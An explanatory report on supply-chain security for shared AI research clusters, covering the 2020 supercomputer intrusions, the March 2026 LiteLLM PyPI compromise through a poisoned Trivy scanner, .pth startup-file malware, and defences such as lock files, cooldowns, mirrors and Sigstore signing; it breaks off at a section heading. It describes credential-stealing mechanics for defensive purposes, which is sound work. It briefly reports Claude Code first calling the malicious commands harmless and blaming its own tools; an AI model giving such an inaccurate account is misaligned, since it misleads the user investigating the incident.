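# Software supply-chain security for shared AI research platforms

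## What a shared AI research platform runs and what can be tampered with

Software supply-chain security means protecting software on its way from the people who write it to the computers that run it. The chain includes the source code, the packages it depends on, the machines that turn it into installable files, and the sites where people download those files. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes attacks, in which someone alters software before it reaches its users, from vulnerabilities, which are unintended flaws that spread with the software into everything built on it.

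A shared platform is a computing service on which many researchers run their own software. The most familiar kind is the university or national cluster, in which many computers share a fast network and a file system, and a program called a scheduler assigns users' work to them. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, counts about 40 university machines, about six regional ones and one national one in the United Kingdom in 2020. The University of Bath's machine had 3,000 processor cores, and the national machine had 120,000.

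A federated national programme, such as the US National AI Research Resource, lets researchers apply through one process for time on machines that different institutions own and run. A public model hub stores models and datasets for anyone to download. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls Hugging Face the de facto hub for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can copy. Files from a hub mostly run on other systems, so one bad upload can reach many clusters.

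### One job from login to result

Suppose a doctoral student wants to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further, in her case on a small dataset of her own. From her laptop, she connects to the cluster's login node, the machine reachable from the internet, through SSH, the usual protocol for working on a remote computer. She logs in with a pair of keys instead of a password. The cluster holds the public key, and the private key stays in a file on her laptop. On the cluster, she pulls a container image, which packs a program together with its libraries and most of an operating system's files, from a public registry. She installs a few Python packages missing from the image from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and the installer also fetches their dependencies, the other packages they need to run. She downloads a model of several gigabytes from Hugging Face.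 Then she writes a short script and submits it to the scheduler, which finds a machine with free graphics processors (GPUs) and runs the script there under her account. The results go into a directory her research group shares.

| Step | Whom she has to trust | Where someone could change a file |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The university's identity service, the cluster's administrators, anyone with control of her laptop | The SSH program or the keys, on the laptop or on the login node |
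| Pulling the container | Whoever built the image, the makers of the older images beneath it, the registry | An older image, the build recipe, the copy in the registry |
| Installing packages | The authors of each package and each dependency, their build services, PyPI | The source code, the build service, the upload to PyPI |
| Downloading the model | Whoever trained it, whoever converted or uploaded it, the hub | The training data, the training machine, the uploader's account |
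| Running the job | The administrators, the makers of the scheduler and the GPU drivers, her own group | System software, the group's directory, her home directory |

Each package, image, model and dataset in this job is an artifact, a file that somebody distributes and somebody else uses. Most are produced by a build, a step that turns input files and settings into output files. Chaudhuri and colleagues identify the points where an attacker can interfere between author and user: the code, the build system, the dependencies and the repository that distributes the finished package.

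The student picked perhaps a dozen of these files herself, and the rest came with them. Cesarano and Monperrus studied 48 open-source projects with documented use in production AI systems, from data collection to model serving. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Following every chain of dependencies to its end gives 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. One fine-tuning job uses only part of that code, but still far more than a research group could read.

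Containers make it harder to see what a platform is running. The recipe for an image can stack several older images and add packages from several registries, so no single file lists everything inside, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. The image may also be built outside the cluster, where its operators can't see the process. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes the supercomputing centre of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which runs images with Apptainer, the most common container program on research clusters. Building an image there would take administrator rights that ordinary users don't have, so they build on their own computers and copy the result over. Models add to the difficulty because some model files can run code as they load, and nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its weights.

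### What an attacker gains

When a student runs a package that contains malicious code, the code gets all of her account's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need to break in. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how, in early 2026, a compromised release of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, sent its users' cloud credentials and SSH keys to attackers.

The best evidence of what a thief can take from a cluster comes from break-ins that didn't start in the software supply chain. In November 2026 intruders entered Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, through a public dashboard, according to Jungco (2026), in *Japan Shuts Down Fugaku Supercomputer After Cyberattack*. RIKEN, the institute that runs it, shut the machine down. In its second report, on 20 November, RIKEN said 430 keys for outside connections were affected and that it would treat personal details of 4,222 users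 as leaked, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). The keys give access to other supercomputers and to commercial clouds, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026).

An attack spread across Europe through keys of this kind in the spring of 2020. Davenport, who commanded the response at Bath, explains why it spread so easily. Researchers start on a university machine and move up to larger ones, and heavy users keep accounts on as many machines as they can get. SSH stores a list of every system a user has visited in her home directory, and a second file often holds the host names, user names and keys for reaching them. Davenport calls the two files "the answer to a villain's prayer". Writing from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Buchmüller (2020) reports in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity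 Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* that the intruders immediately used private keys that had no passphrase, tampered with SSH programs to collect more credentials, and searched command histories for further targets. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the response team of the European Grid Infrastructure, a federation of research computing centres, describing an attacker as "hopping from one victim to another".

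Computing time is itself worth stealing. *Canadian Extradited to US Over Cryptomining Hacks on University Supercomputers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a US grand jury has indicted two Canadian men on charges of hijacking university supercomputers for years to mine a cryptocurrency. The Grid team also blamed mining in 2020, but Davenport thought the mining might be camouflage, and Buchmüller called the motive unknown.

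Code running under the student's account can rewrite any script, container or model that she has permission to change in the group's shared directory. A colleague who runs the altered file gives the attacker access to a second account. The same code could also change the group's results by altering a few training examples or evaluation scores. Usage records may reveal stolen GPU hours, but they don't show these changes. Prout and colleagues list lost trust in a machine's data and computations among the consequences of a breach.

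The 2020 attacks harmed researchers mostly through lost time. Bath's cluster, which had 400 users, was offline from 13 to 22 May. The Flemish supercomputer centres announced in VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) that they would revoke every SSH key uploaded before that date, although their checks had found nothing abnormal. Buchmüller lists full reinstallation and a reset of every password, then a lasting change to how people log in. An ordinary key now works only for an hour after a login with a second factor, such as a one-time code. A key for automated work can run only one command, needs an administrator's approval and expires after a month.

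### What user permissions contain

Clusters generally run Linux, which gives every file an owner and a group and sets separate rights for the owner, the group and everyone else. The student's account can change her own files and some of her group's, but it cannot replace the shared compilers or open another group's private data. A poisoned package that she installs has the same limits.

By default, users can see which programs others are running and with what commands, and a GPU keeps the previous job's data in its memory when the next user takes over. Lincoln Laboratory therefore hides each user's programs from the others, gives a compute node to one user at a time, blocks network connections between different users' programs and clears the GPUs between jobs. Users can share files only through project groups that a responsible person has approved. Prout and colleagues write that these measures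 limit the damage from misbehaving code to "just that user's account". They acknowledge that a few leaks remain, such as file names in the temporary directories that everyone can write to, and some direct traffic over the fast network.

The burden on users is mainly paperwork, and some find the formal project groups bureaucratic. It is harder to persuade people to accept measures that slow their systems. Patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, slowed systems by 15 to 40 per cent, and some industries declined to accept that slowdown.

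Confining an intruder to one account also depends on the operating system having no exploitable flaw. On most of the systems attacked in 2020, according to Buchmüller, the intruders had installed a backdoor that turned an ordinary account into root, the account with full control. Two of the programs they used seemed to derive from published demonstrations of flaws catalogued in 2017 and 2018. Davenport believes the intruders at Bath used a flaw that nobody had yet published, and wrote in 2026 that the wider community still did not know what it was. Bath updated its cluster only once a year, because jobs ran for up to a week and emptying the machine could take even longer. Containers do not guarantee confinement either. Guo (2024), in *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, lists escape from a container among the threats to a shared cluster, along with data leaks between users.

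Operators may not check the software that users bring in. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), divides a cluster into zones for access, management, computing and storage, and keeps users' own software out of the management and storage zones. It requires integrity checks on the system's own programs and firmware, but not on software that users install. It describes regular integrity checks of an entire parallel file system as infeasible, and periodic malware scans as often infeasible. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since published the final version. Under the draft, a cluster can meet every requirement even if none of its staff has looked at the student's container, packages or model. She has to check those herself, using evidence from the people who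 made them.

### Four questions about a file

Asking whether a file can be trusted combines four questions: is it unchanged, who vouched for it, how was it made, and is it harmless? To see how these questions differ, suppose that a program for testing language models comes with a settings file containing a single character. If the character is 1, the program drops every test question that also occurs in the model's training data. If it is 0, the program keeps those questions, and a model trained on the answers scores too high.

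A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a standard method, always gives 64 hexadecimal digits. For the two versions of the settings file, with no line break after the character, the hashes are:

```
1    6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
0    5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9
```

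The two files differ by one bit, but their hashes look completely different. If the student expects a hash that begins 6b86 and her download gives 5fec, the file has changed. She needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash, since an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed beside it. Pinning makes the comparison routine. She records the exact version of each dependency, or better its hash, and the installer refuses anything else, so a malicious new release cannot be installed unnoticed. Pinning does not help if the file was already bad when she pinned it, because the installer will keep accepting that file.

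A signature ties a hash to a person or an organisation. The maintainer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key for that exact hash, wherever the copy of the file came from. This doesn't prove that the signer inspected the file, or that the key hadn't been stolen. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their models, but Chaudhuri and colleagues noted in 2024 that few did, and suspected that the work of managing keys put people off.

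A provenance attestation is a signed record of how an artifact was made, including its source, build service and inputs. For the settings file, it would name the project's repository, the exact revision and the service that packed the release. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components inside an artifact. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, an SBOM covers what is in the artifact, while signed provenance also covers how it was made. An SBOM is most useful when someone finds a flaw in a deeply buried component. Log4j, a logging library with a notorious flaw, was as many as twelve layers down in the software that depended on it.

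Outsiders can check such a record if the build is reproducible. Anyone who repeats the build from the same inputs gets the same bytes, so a different hash points to interference at the original build service. Trained models cannot be checked this way. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that GPU scheduling and numerical rounding vary from run to run and that the differences compound over millions of training steps, so two untampered runs on the same machines produce different weights. A model's hash therefore identifies the file but does not show how the model was trained. Someone who controls the training cluster can plant hidden behaviour in a model and still issue a valid attestation for it.

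If an intruder takes over the maintainer's account and changes the 1 to a 0 in the project's source code, the official build service packages the new release, signs it and records its provenance. The student downloads the file, and its hash, which begins 5fec, matches the one the project published. The signature is valid, and the attestation correctly names the repository, the revision and the build service. An outsider who repeats the build gets the same byte. Yet every test score from then on is liable to be too high.

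The byte isn't malicious in itself, since a 0 in that place might be the right setting in another program. To find the harm, someone has to read the change and understand how the program uses it, or notice that the scores have jumped and ask why. The checks are still useful because they rule out a swap at the registry or on the way to the cluster, and an investigator can use the provenance record to find the revision that changed the 1 to a 0.

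### How research use differs

Companies can shorten the list of files that raise these questions. Prout and colleagues observe that company staff run a limited number of approved applications, whereas nearly every user of a research cluster writes code and few have programming as their main expertise. Researchers also frequently adopt new packages. In the NIST draft, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a list of permitted software may be impractical where users bring in or compile their own, because someone would have to update the list continuously.

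Users also come and go quickly, with a new class of students arriving every autumn. Prout and colleagues conclude that training users to write secure code is impractical, so the system has to keep them apart. Separation is a good way to limit the damage one user can do to another, but it protects much less against a poisoned package, which can corrupt a student's results inside her own account however well the separation works.

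People get little credit for maintaining research software. In *Securing an Open and Trustworthy Ecosystem for Research Infrastructure and Applications (SOTERIA)*, which presents a container registry for US researchers, Bockelman points out that a paper counts as a publication whether or not anyone else can install its code. Training in software engineering is poor or absent. Bockelman sees one advantage over industry in the network of trust and reputation that scientists already have through their publication records. That network has not yet produced much protection. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) found that most research software lacks adequate defences against supply-chain threats, even defences that take little effort.

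Researchers also have good scientific reasons to keep using old software. Repeating a result may require the same versions of the same libraries, which a container preserves along with their flaws. Bockelman's examples of such flaws include Heartbleed, a well-known vulnerability in a widely used encryption library. Pinning software to a fixed version blocks both later malicious releases and later security fixes. Whole machines can also become outdated. In 2020, Bath's cluster ran a frozen version of its operating system, and the firm that had assembled the cluster had gone into liquidation. *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the responsible minister blamed the May 2026 breach of South Africa's Lengau supercomputer on vulnerabilities in an ageing system, some of whose parts the vendors no longer fully supported.

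At Lincoln Laboratory, users copied and modified one another's containers. After a few years, old images had accumulated in the home and group directories, and their owners could not remember why they were keeping them. The centre now prefers to install shared applications in group areas, where users switch on the ones they need, and it enables containers for teams whose work needs them.

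## LiteLLM, March 2026: a poisoned Python package reaches research clusters

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets software call models from many providers. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, often unknowingly, because agent frameworks and other AI tools depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, both of which stole credentials from the machines they ran on. The attackers had obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM's releases, probably through a security scanner, and did not change its source code.

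### From a security scanner to a publishing token

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, an open-source program that checks other software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically on a build service whenever their code changes. In late February 2026, according to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own automation on GitHub and stole a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the ones that still worked to publish a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool, so projects that requested an old version received the attackers' code. The malicious code stole data before the real scan ran, so users saw the output they expected.

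LiteLLM's developers ran the Trivy scanner on their build service. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the developers had not pinned Trivy to a version, that every step of the build shared one environment, and that this environment held permanent PyPI credentials. The scanner needed only to read code, but it could also read the token for publishing releases.

The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), also traces the stolen token to Trivy. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* treats this as a working hypothesis. Boost sampled logs of LiteLLM's scanning job from between 19 and 24 March, and every sampled run had installed the clean Trivy version, 0.69.3. If Trivy was the source, the poisoned copy probably came through another channel, such as a direct download by a developer. The scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets.

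The attackers could use the token to upload directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, which anyone comparing the two sites could have noticed. LiteLLM's developers then began replacing the permanent token with short-lived credentials tied to their release pipeline, but *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers compromised the pipeline itself in October 2026.

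### Code that runs without an import

A Python package's code normally runs only when a program imports it. Version 1.82.7 worked that way. The attackers had put the stealer in the part of LiteLLM that runs a proxy server, so a researcher who never imported that part was safe.

Version 1.82.8 added a startup file. Whenever Python starts, it checks the environment's directory of installed packages for files whose names end in `.pth`. These files normally list extra directories to search for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import statement, and one such line can launch a larger program. The only way Boost found to prevent this is to start Python with a special flag. If the student from the previous section has 1.82.8 in her environment, even a script that only draws a graph will run the stealer.

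FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), posted on the day of the attack, reports that the code then collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and command histories, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it found credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, it tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the cluster.

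Startup files are especially dangerous in a shared environment. A research group may keep one Python environment in its project directory so that ten people don't each have to install PyTorch. If one member's upgrade installs the poisoned package, every colleague who then starts Python in that environment runs the stealer under their own account. The separation between users described in the previous section doesn't prevent this, because the colleagues run the file themselves.

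Forgotten environments make the problem worse. One that someone built on the morning of 24 March still contains the malicious file. If a new student revives it two years later to repeat a result, the code will run again and search for her keys.

Removing the package may not get rid of the malware either. The LiteLLM malware tried to set up a background service in the user's home directory, and installers keep caches that can restore a deleted package. In December 2026, researchers at the security company Island described a campaign in which the malicious code wrote its own startup file, which kept running after the user uninstalled the package, according to The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026).

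People found the LiteLLM attack quickly because the attackers had made a mistake. Their startup file launched a second copy of Python, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on. An engineer at FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM, saw a laptop freeze under 11,000 processes. The package had arrived through a code editor plugin, along with 76 other packages. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code at first attributed the crash to its own tools and called the suspicious commands harmless, but it identified the malware 27 minutes into the investigation.

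### How long the packages were available

A cluster's staff need to know the hours of exposure to decide which installations and logs to check, but the published figures differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with PyPI quarantining the packages at 11:25 UTC. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives three hours, with the quarantine at about 13:38. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

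The two short figures can't be right, because FutureSearch's own engineer downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58 and found the startup file in it. PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes deserves the most weight because its staff run the registry, though they give durations and no clock times. Counted from the first upload at 10:39, that period ends at 13:11. PyPI's staff also say the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which would be 11:58 if counted from 10:39. The FutureSearch engineer emailed PyPI's security address at 11:58, which suggests that 10:39 is the right starting point and that the quarantine came at about 13:11.

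The download counts differ because they cover different periods. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in the first 46 minutes, and PyPI counted over 119,000 in the whole period. A build service may install the same package hundreds of times a day, so neither figure is the number of victims.

LiteLLM also asks anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for it. Its developers and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00. The exposure lasted about two and a half hours for most purposes, but searching the longer window is safer. A cluster with its own cache of PyPI packages should also search past 16:00, because a cache can keep serving a file after PyPI deletes it.

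### What clusters told their users

The Vrije Universiteit Brussel's computing centre, VUB-HPC, told users in *LiteLLM python package compromised* (2026) that the attack did not affect any centrally installed module (a program that staff install once and users switch on when they need it) or container. This was because VUB had not yet installed LiteLLM centrally, so the notice is not evidence that central installation would have kept the bad version out. VUB asked users to check every system they had access to, including laptops, local servers and automated build pipelines.

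Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC) gave more detailed instructions. Its *Security Alert* (2026) set the window from 18:39 on 24 March to midnight, Singapore time, which matches the 10:39 to 16:00 UTC that LiteLLM gave. It warned users that frameworks such as CrewAI and LangChain could have installed the package without their asking for it. It told them to check their installed version with pip, Python's standard installer, go back to 1.82.6 if they had a bad one, and replace every key and password the environment could reach. Middle East Technical University (METU) in Ankara passed on the developers' advice in its *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026).

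Pip is a Python program, so using it to look up the version in an infected environment runs the startup file again. It is safer to search the directories for the file, `litellm_init.pth`, without starting Python, and LiteLLM also gives a command for this. In its notice, NSCC neither mentions it nor tells users to empty their installer caches.

Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Security advisory regarding Python/Conda/pip/PyPI* (2021) warned users that nobody vets PyPI centrally and advised them to double-check a package's name before installing it. That advice protects against packages with deliberately misspelled names, but it would not have helped in March 2026, when the poisoned package had the correct name.

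Neither VUB nor NSCC reported an infected user, but a centre can easily miss one. Administrators can read users' home directories, so they could search them for `litellm_init.pth`, or for the folder that pip leaves beside each package to record its version. Searching for one file name takes far less work than hashing an entire file system, which the NIST draft described in the previous section calls infeasible. The search can still take a long time where users keep hundreds of millions of small files.

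The search would miss a lot. It would not see the packages inside a container image in the single-file SIF format unless somebody opened the image. It would also find no trace of an environment that a user created for one job and then deleted, even if the theft succeeded. The centre cannot search the student's laptop, which holds the key she logs in with. Network logs can show that a machine looked up the attackers' address, but on a login node with fifty people logged in, they may not show whose program did it. The stolen data was encrypted when it left, so the logs would not show what it contained.

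### Pins and hash-locked installs

Most of the protection therefore has to come before the installation. Whether a project received the bad versions depended largely on how it had written down its need for LiteLLM. FutureSearch gives these examples:

```
litellm                 any version         exposed
litellm>=1.80           1.80 or later       exposed
litellm>=1.0,<2.0       below 2.0           exposed
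litellm>=1.0,<1.82      below 1.82          safe
litellm==1.80.0         exactly 1.80.0      safe
```

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88 per cent) had version requirements that allowed a compromised version. Only 209 specified an exact safe version. PyPI estimated from the download rate that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version.

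The packages' developers had a practical reason to leave the range open. If one package requires LiteLLM 1.80.0 and another requires 1.81.3, nobody can install both in the same environment. Exact pins therefore suit a finished project, such as the student's fine-tuning job, better than a library for others to build on. Even in a finished project, they cover only the project that contains them. The FutureSearch engineer's own code had an old version of LiteLLM and a rule against newer ones, and it stayed clean, but the editor's plugin had no such rule and installed 1.82.8 on the same laptop.

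A hash-locked install extends pinning by hash to every package in the environment, including indirect dependencies. A tool records the packages and their hashes in a lock file, and the installer accepts nothing else. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records versions but not hashes. Someone installing from a lock file made before 24 March could not have received either bad version. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build recipe pinned the package versions.

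The attack on Trivy shows why the hash matters as well as the version. Projects that requested Trivy's companion tool by version number had pinned it in a sense, but the attackers could move that number to different code. A project that specified the exact revision by its hash would have kept the old code.

As with any pin, a lock file helps only if the package files were clean when the student made it. If she had made or refreshed it at noon on 24 March, it would have recorded the hash of 1.82.8, and her installer would have accepted that version from any cache that still held it. After PyPI deleted the file, installs without a cached copy would have failed.

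A lock file needs regular maintenance, because for each security fix somebody has to update it, test the result and find out which other packages no longer work. Many clusters also compile PyTorch and similar packages for their own processors, and a file compiled on site has a different hash from the one on PyPI. The installer rejects it, so the student needs one lock file for her laptop and another for the cluster, or has to give up the faster version.

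### A seven-day cooldown

A cooldown doesn't need a list, because the installer ignores every release younger than a set age and takes the newest one that is old enough. The rule can apply to a whole machine, so it also covers indirect dependencies and tools such as the editor's plugin, if they use the same installer and settings. Here is the attack as it happened, with the effect of a seven-day cooldown beside it.

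| Time (UTC) | What happened | With a seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March, evening | Attackers release Trivy 0.69.4 and redirect old version labels | A build service refuses 0.69.4, but may accept the redirected labels |
| 24 March, 10:39 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 appears on PyPI | The installer ignores it until 31 March, 10:39 |
| 24 March, 10:52 | LiteLLM 1.82.8 appears | The installer ignores it until 31 March, 10:52 |
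| 24 March, 10:58 | The FutureSearch engineer's editor installs 1.82.8 | The editor gets an older, clean version |
| 24 March, about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines both versions | Nothing changes for the user |
| 24 March, by 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions | Nothing changes for the user |
| 30 March | LiteLLM announces a clean release, 1.83.0 | The installer ignores it until about 6 April |
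| 31 March, 10:39 | | The delay on 1.82.7 ends, but the file is long gone |

Waiting three hours before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid the poisoned LiteLLM package. The redirected Trivy labels are harder to catch because the attackers copied the original dates onto their replacement code. A rule based on those dates would have classified the code as several years old.

Other attacks have been similarly brief. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, found that eight of the ten attacks he examined had lasted less than a week. Both counts include only attacks that somebody discovered. An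 undetected malicious release may have been online for months, and a week's delay would not block it.

The method depends on somebody finding the malware during the wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait leave others to install first and suffer the damage. The LiteLLM case partly supports this objection, because the engineer who first alerted PyPI had installed the package six minutes after its release, and PyPI received 13 reports from worried users. If everyone had waited a week, the laptop-crashing bug that exposed the malware would have gone unnoticed during that time.

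Security researchers also find malware by regularly scanning PyPI, and reports from a trusted group can trigger an automatic quarantine. Such reports led to the quarantine of Telnyx, another package that attackers poisoned after the Trivy theft, but it took 3 hours and 42 minutes. Attackers are also working on ways to evade the scanners. The malicious code that Island described in December stays encrypted until it finds signs of a real developer's project around it, so a scanner that tests the package alone won't detect it.

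The main drawback of a cooldown is that it also delays good releases. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), a sceptical reply to Woodruff, points out that users wait longer for bug fixes and for patches to known vulnerabilities, often when they need them urgently. Some tools exempt security updates, and Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, does so by default. With pip and uv, a faster alternative to pip, users have to lift the delay by hand, so they need to know that there is an urgent update to install.

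AI researchers will run into the delay more often than most. A new model may need a library version released that morning, and under a cooldown the installation fails or produces an older version that can't load the model. For pip, PyPI suggests setting the delay to zero for one command, but this also removes the delay for every dependency the command fetches. Many people received LiteLLM as a dependency of another package.

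Seven days has become the usual cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot and found 135 that had adopted a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3 per cent used seven days. Few projects set separate delays for large and small updates.

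A cluster can set a default for its users, but not reliably. Pip gained the convenient form of the setting only in version 26.1, which PyPI announced for April 2026, and each old Python environment has its own old copy of pip. A container usually has its own configuration too, so the cluster's default may not apply inside it.

### Mirrors and compute nodes without internet access

An institution can also run a mirror, a server that holds copies of PyPI packages for its users to install. The protection it gives depends on when it copies new releases. If a user had requested version 1.82.8 on 24 March, a mirror that fetches packages on first request would have fetched it and might have kept supplying it after PyPI deleted it. A mirror that waits a week before copying new releases gives all its users a cooldown, even those who don't know what one is. Secure data environments go further and offer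 only packages from an approved list.

A delayed mirror protects only those who use it, so the cluster also has to block direct access to PyPI. If the student needs this morning's release, she then has to ask the staff, who must decide whether it is safe. The staff also have to watch for security fixes and let them through early, remove packages that turn out to be malicious, and store many versions of large GPU packages. If the mirror fails, nobody on the cluster can install packages from PyPI.

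Some clusters give their compute nodes no internet connection, so a job there cannot install packages and malware inside it cannot send anything out. This would have helped less against the LiteLLM attack than it seems, because users install their software on the login node, which does have a connection, and the startup file would have run there. Even if the student first started Python in a job, where the theft would fail, the file would remain in her home directory, and the theft would succeed the next time she used that environment on the login node.

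The cluster could extend the restriction to the login nodes and allow connections only to approved addresses. That would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending out stolen data, because no cluster had reason to approve the address it used. It might not have stopped the malicious version of Trivy's companion tool, which could fall back on GitHub, a site that a research cluster can hardly block. When the tool could not reach its own server, it looked for a suitable GitHub token and tried to upload the stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's account.

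The isolation means researchers need more time to prepare their jobs. The student has to download every model, dataset and package before she submits her job, and if she forgets one file, the job fails after waiting hours in the queue. The isolation also breaks online services that plot a training run's progress and any experiment that calls a commercial language model. Calling those models is the main reason to install LiteLLM.

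### Attacks on other AI packages

Attackers have reached AI researchers through Python packages before and since. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who used pip to install the nightly test build of PyTorch on Linux received a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch hosted the genuine torchtriton on its own server, but an attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip installed the PyPI copy. With a lock file containing the genuine hash, pip would have rejected the malicious package. A seven-day cooldown on PyPI packages would also have blocked it, but a cooldown makes little sense for people who use nightly builds, since they want software that is a few hours old.

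Lightning, a library many researchers use to organise training runs, had two compromised releases in April 2026, versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. As with LiteLLM, the attackers used new versions of an established package, so a project pinned to an earlier version would not have installed the compromised releases.

The attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, most resembles the one on LiteLLM. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that attackers published versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 within 33 minutes of each other on 17 November 2026. Both versions contained startup files. PyPI had quarantined them by the next day, so a seven-day cooldown would have kept them out, as would a lock file made before the attack.

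The stealer in Agent Framework searched for saved credentials, including those for Hugging Face. When it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, it also requested new access tokens from the cloud service. Replacing all stored keys, as NSCC advised in March, would not cancel those tokens.

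## LiteLLM, October 2026: a malicious release built and signed by the official pipeline

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process so that nobody could publish a package with a stolen PyPI token. On 21 October 2026, an attacker used the new process to release a malicious version, 1.107.0. The developers wrote on LiteLLM's security blog that their pipeline "built, signed and published" it. As in March, the release contained a program that stole credentials whenever Python started, but this time the container images carried LiteLLM's genuine signature.

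### How a build service signs a release

Traditionally, a maintainer signs releases with one private key that she keeps for years. She has to guard it, publish the matching public key where users can find it, and replace both if the private key leaks. Sigstore, a free public signing system, removes the need for a long-lived key.

Suppose the student's research group publishes a small Python package for scoring language models. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, makes each release by following a workflow, a file of instructions in the group's repository. Signing then takes five steps:

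1. GitHub gives the running job an identity token, a short signed statement of the repository, workflow file, branch and revision that the job came from.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority checks GitHub's signature on the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
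4. The job signs the package's hash with the private key and throws the key away.
5. The signature and certificate go into Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Nobody can alter an entry there without leaving evidence, and the recorded time shows that the job signed before the certificate expired.

People call this keyless signing, although each release uses a key for a few minutes. A user can check the result with cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, which tests the hash, the certificate and the log entry. It also compares the identity in the certificate with one the user types in.

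Most of the protection comes from comparing the signer's identity with the expected one. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore certificate for their own workflow, so a stranger can publish an altered copy of the group's package with a valid signature. If the student accepts any valid signature, she will accept the stranger's too, so she has to know in advance which repository and workflow the group uses.

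A signature of this kind ties a file to a workflow, and a provenance attestation also records how the workflow made the file. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a build is protected and documented. An SLSA record identifies the build service, the settings that started the build, and the source code and other inputs, with their hashes. Build level 1 only requires that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the commands that a project runs. The levels do not grade the source code, so malicious code can still be built at level 3. SLSA also does not require the list of inputs to be complete, even at level 3.

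PyPI's trusted publishing system uses the same identity tokens to decide who may upload. A project's owner registers a repository and a workflow file with PyPI. When that workflow has a package ready, it presents its token. If the token matches the registration, PyPI issues an upload credential that expires after 15 minutes. The build machine therefore holds no permanent PyPI token that a poisoned scanner could steal.

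PyPI can also store attestations beside the files. PEP 740, the 2024 standard for them, does not require installers such as pip to check them, so they do not help a student who runs an ordinary install command unless her installer or cluster is configured to check them.

### An unrevoked key and an owner's token

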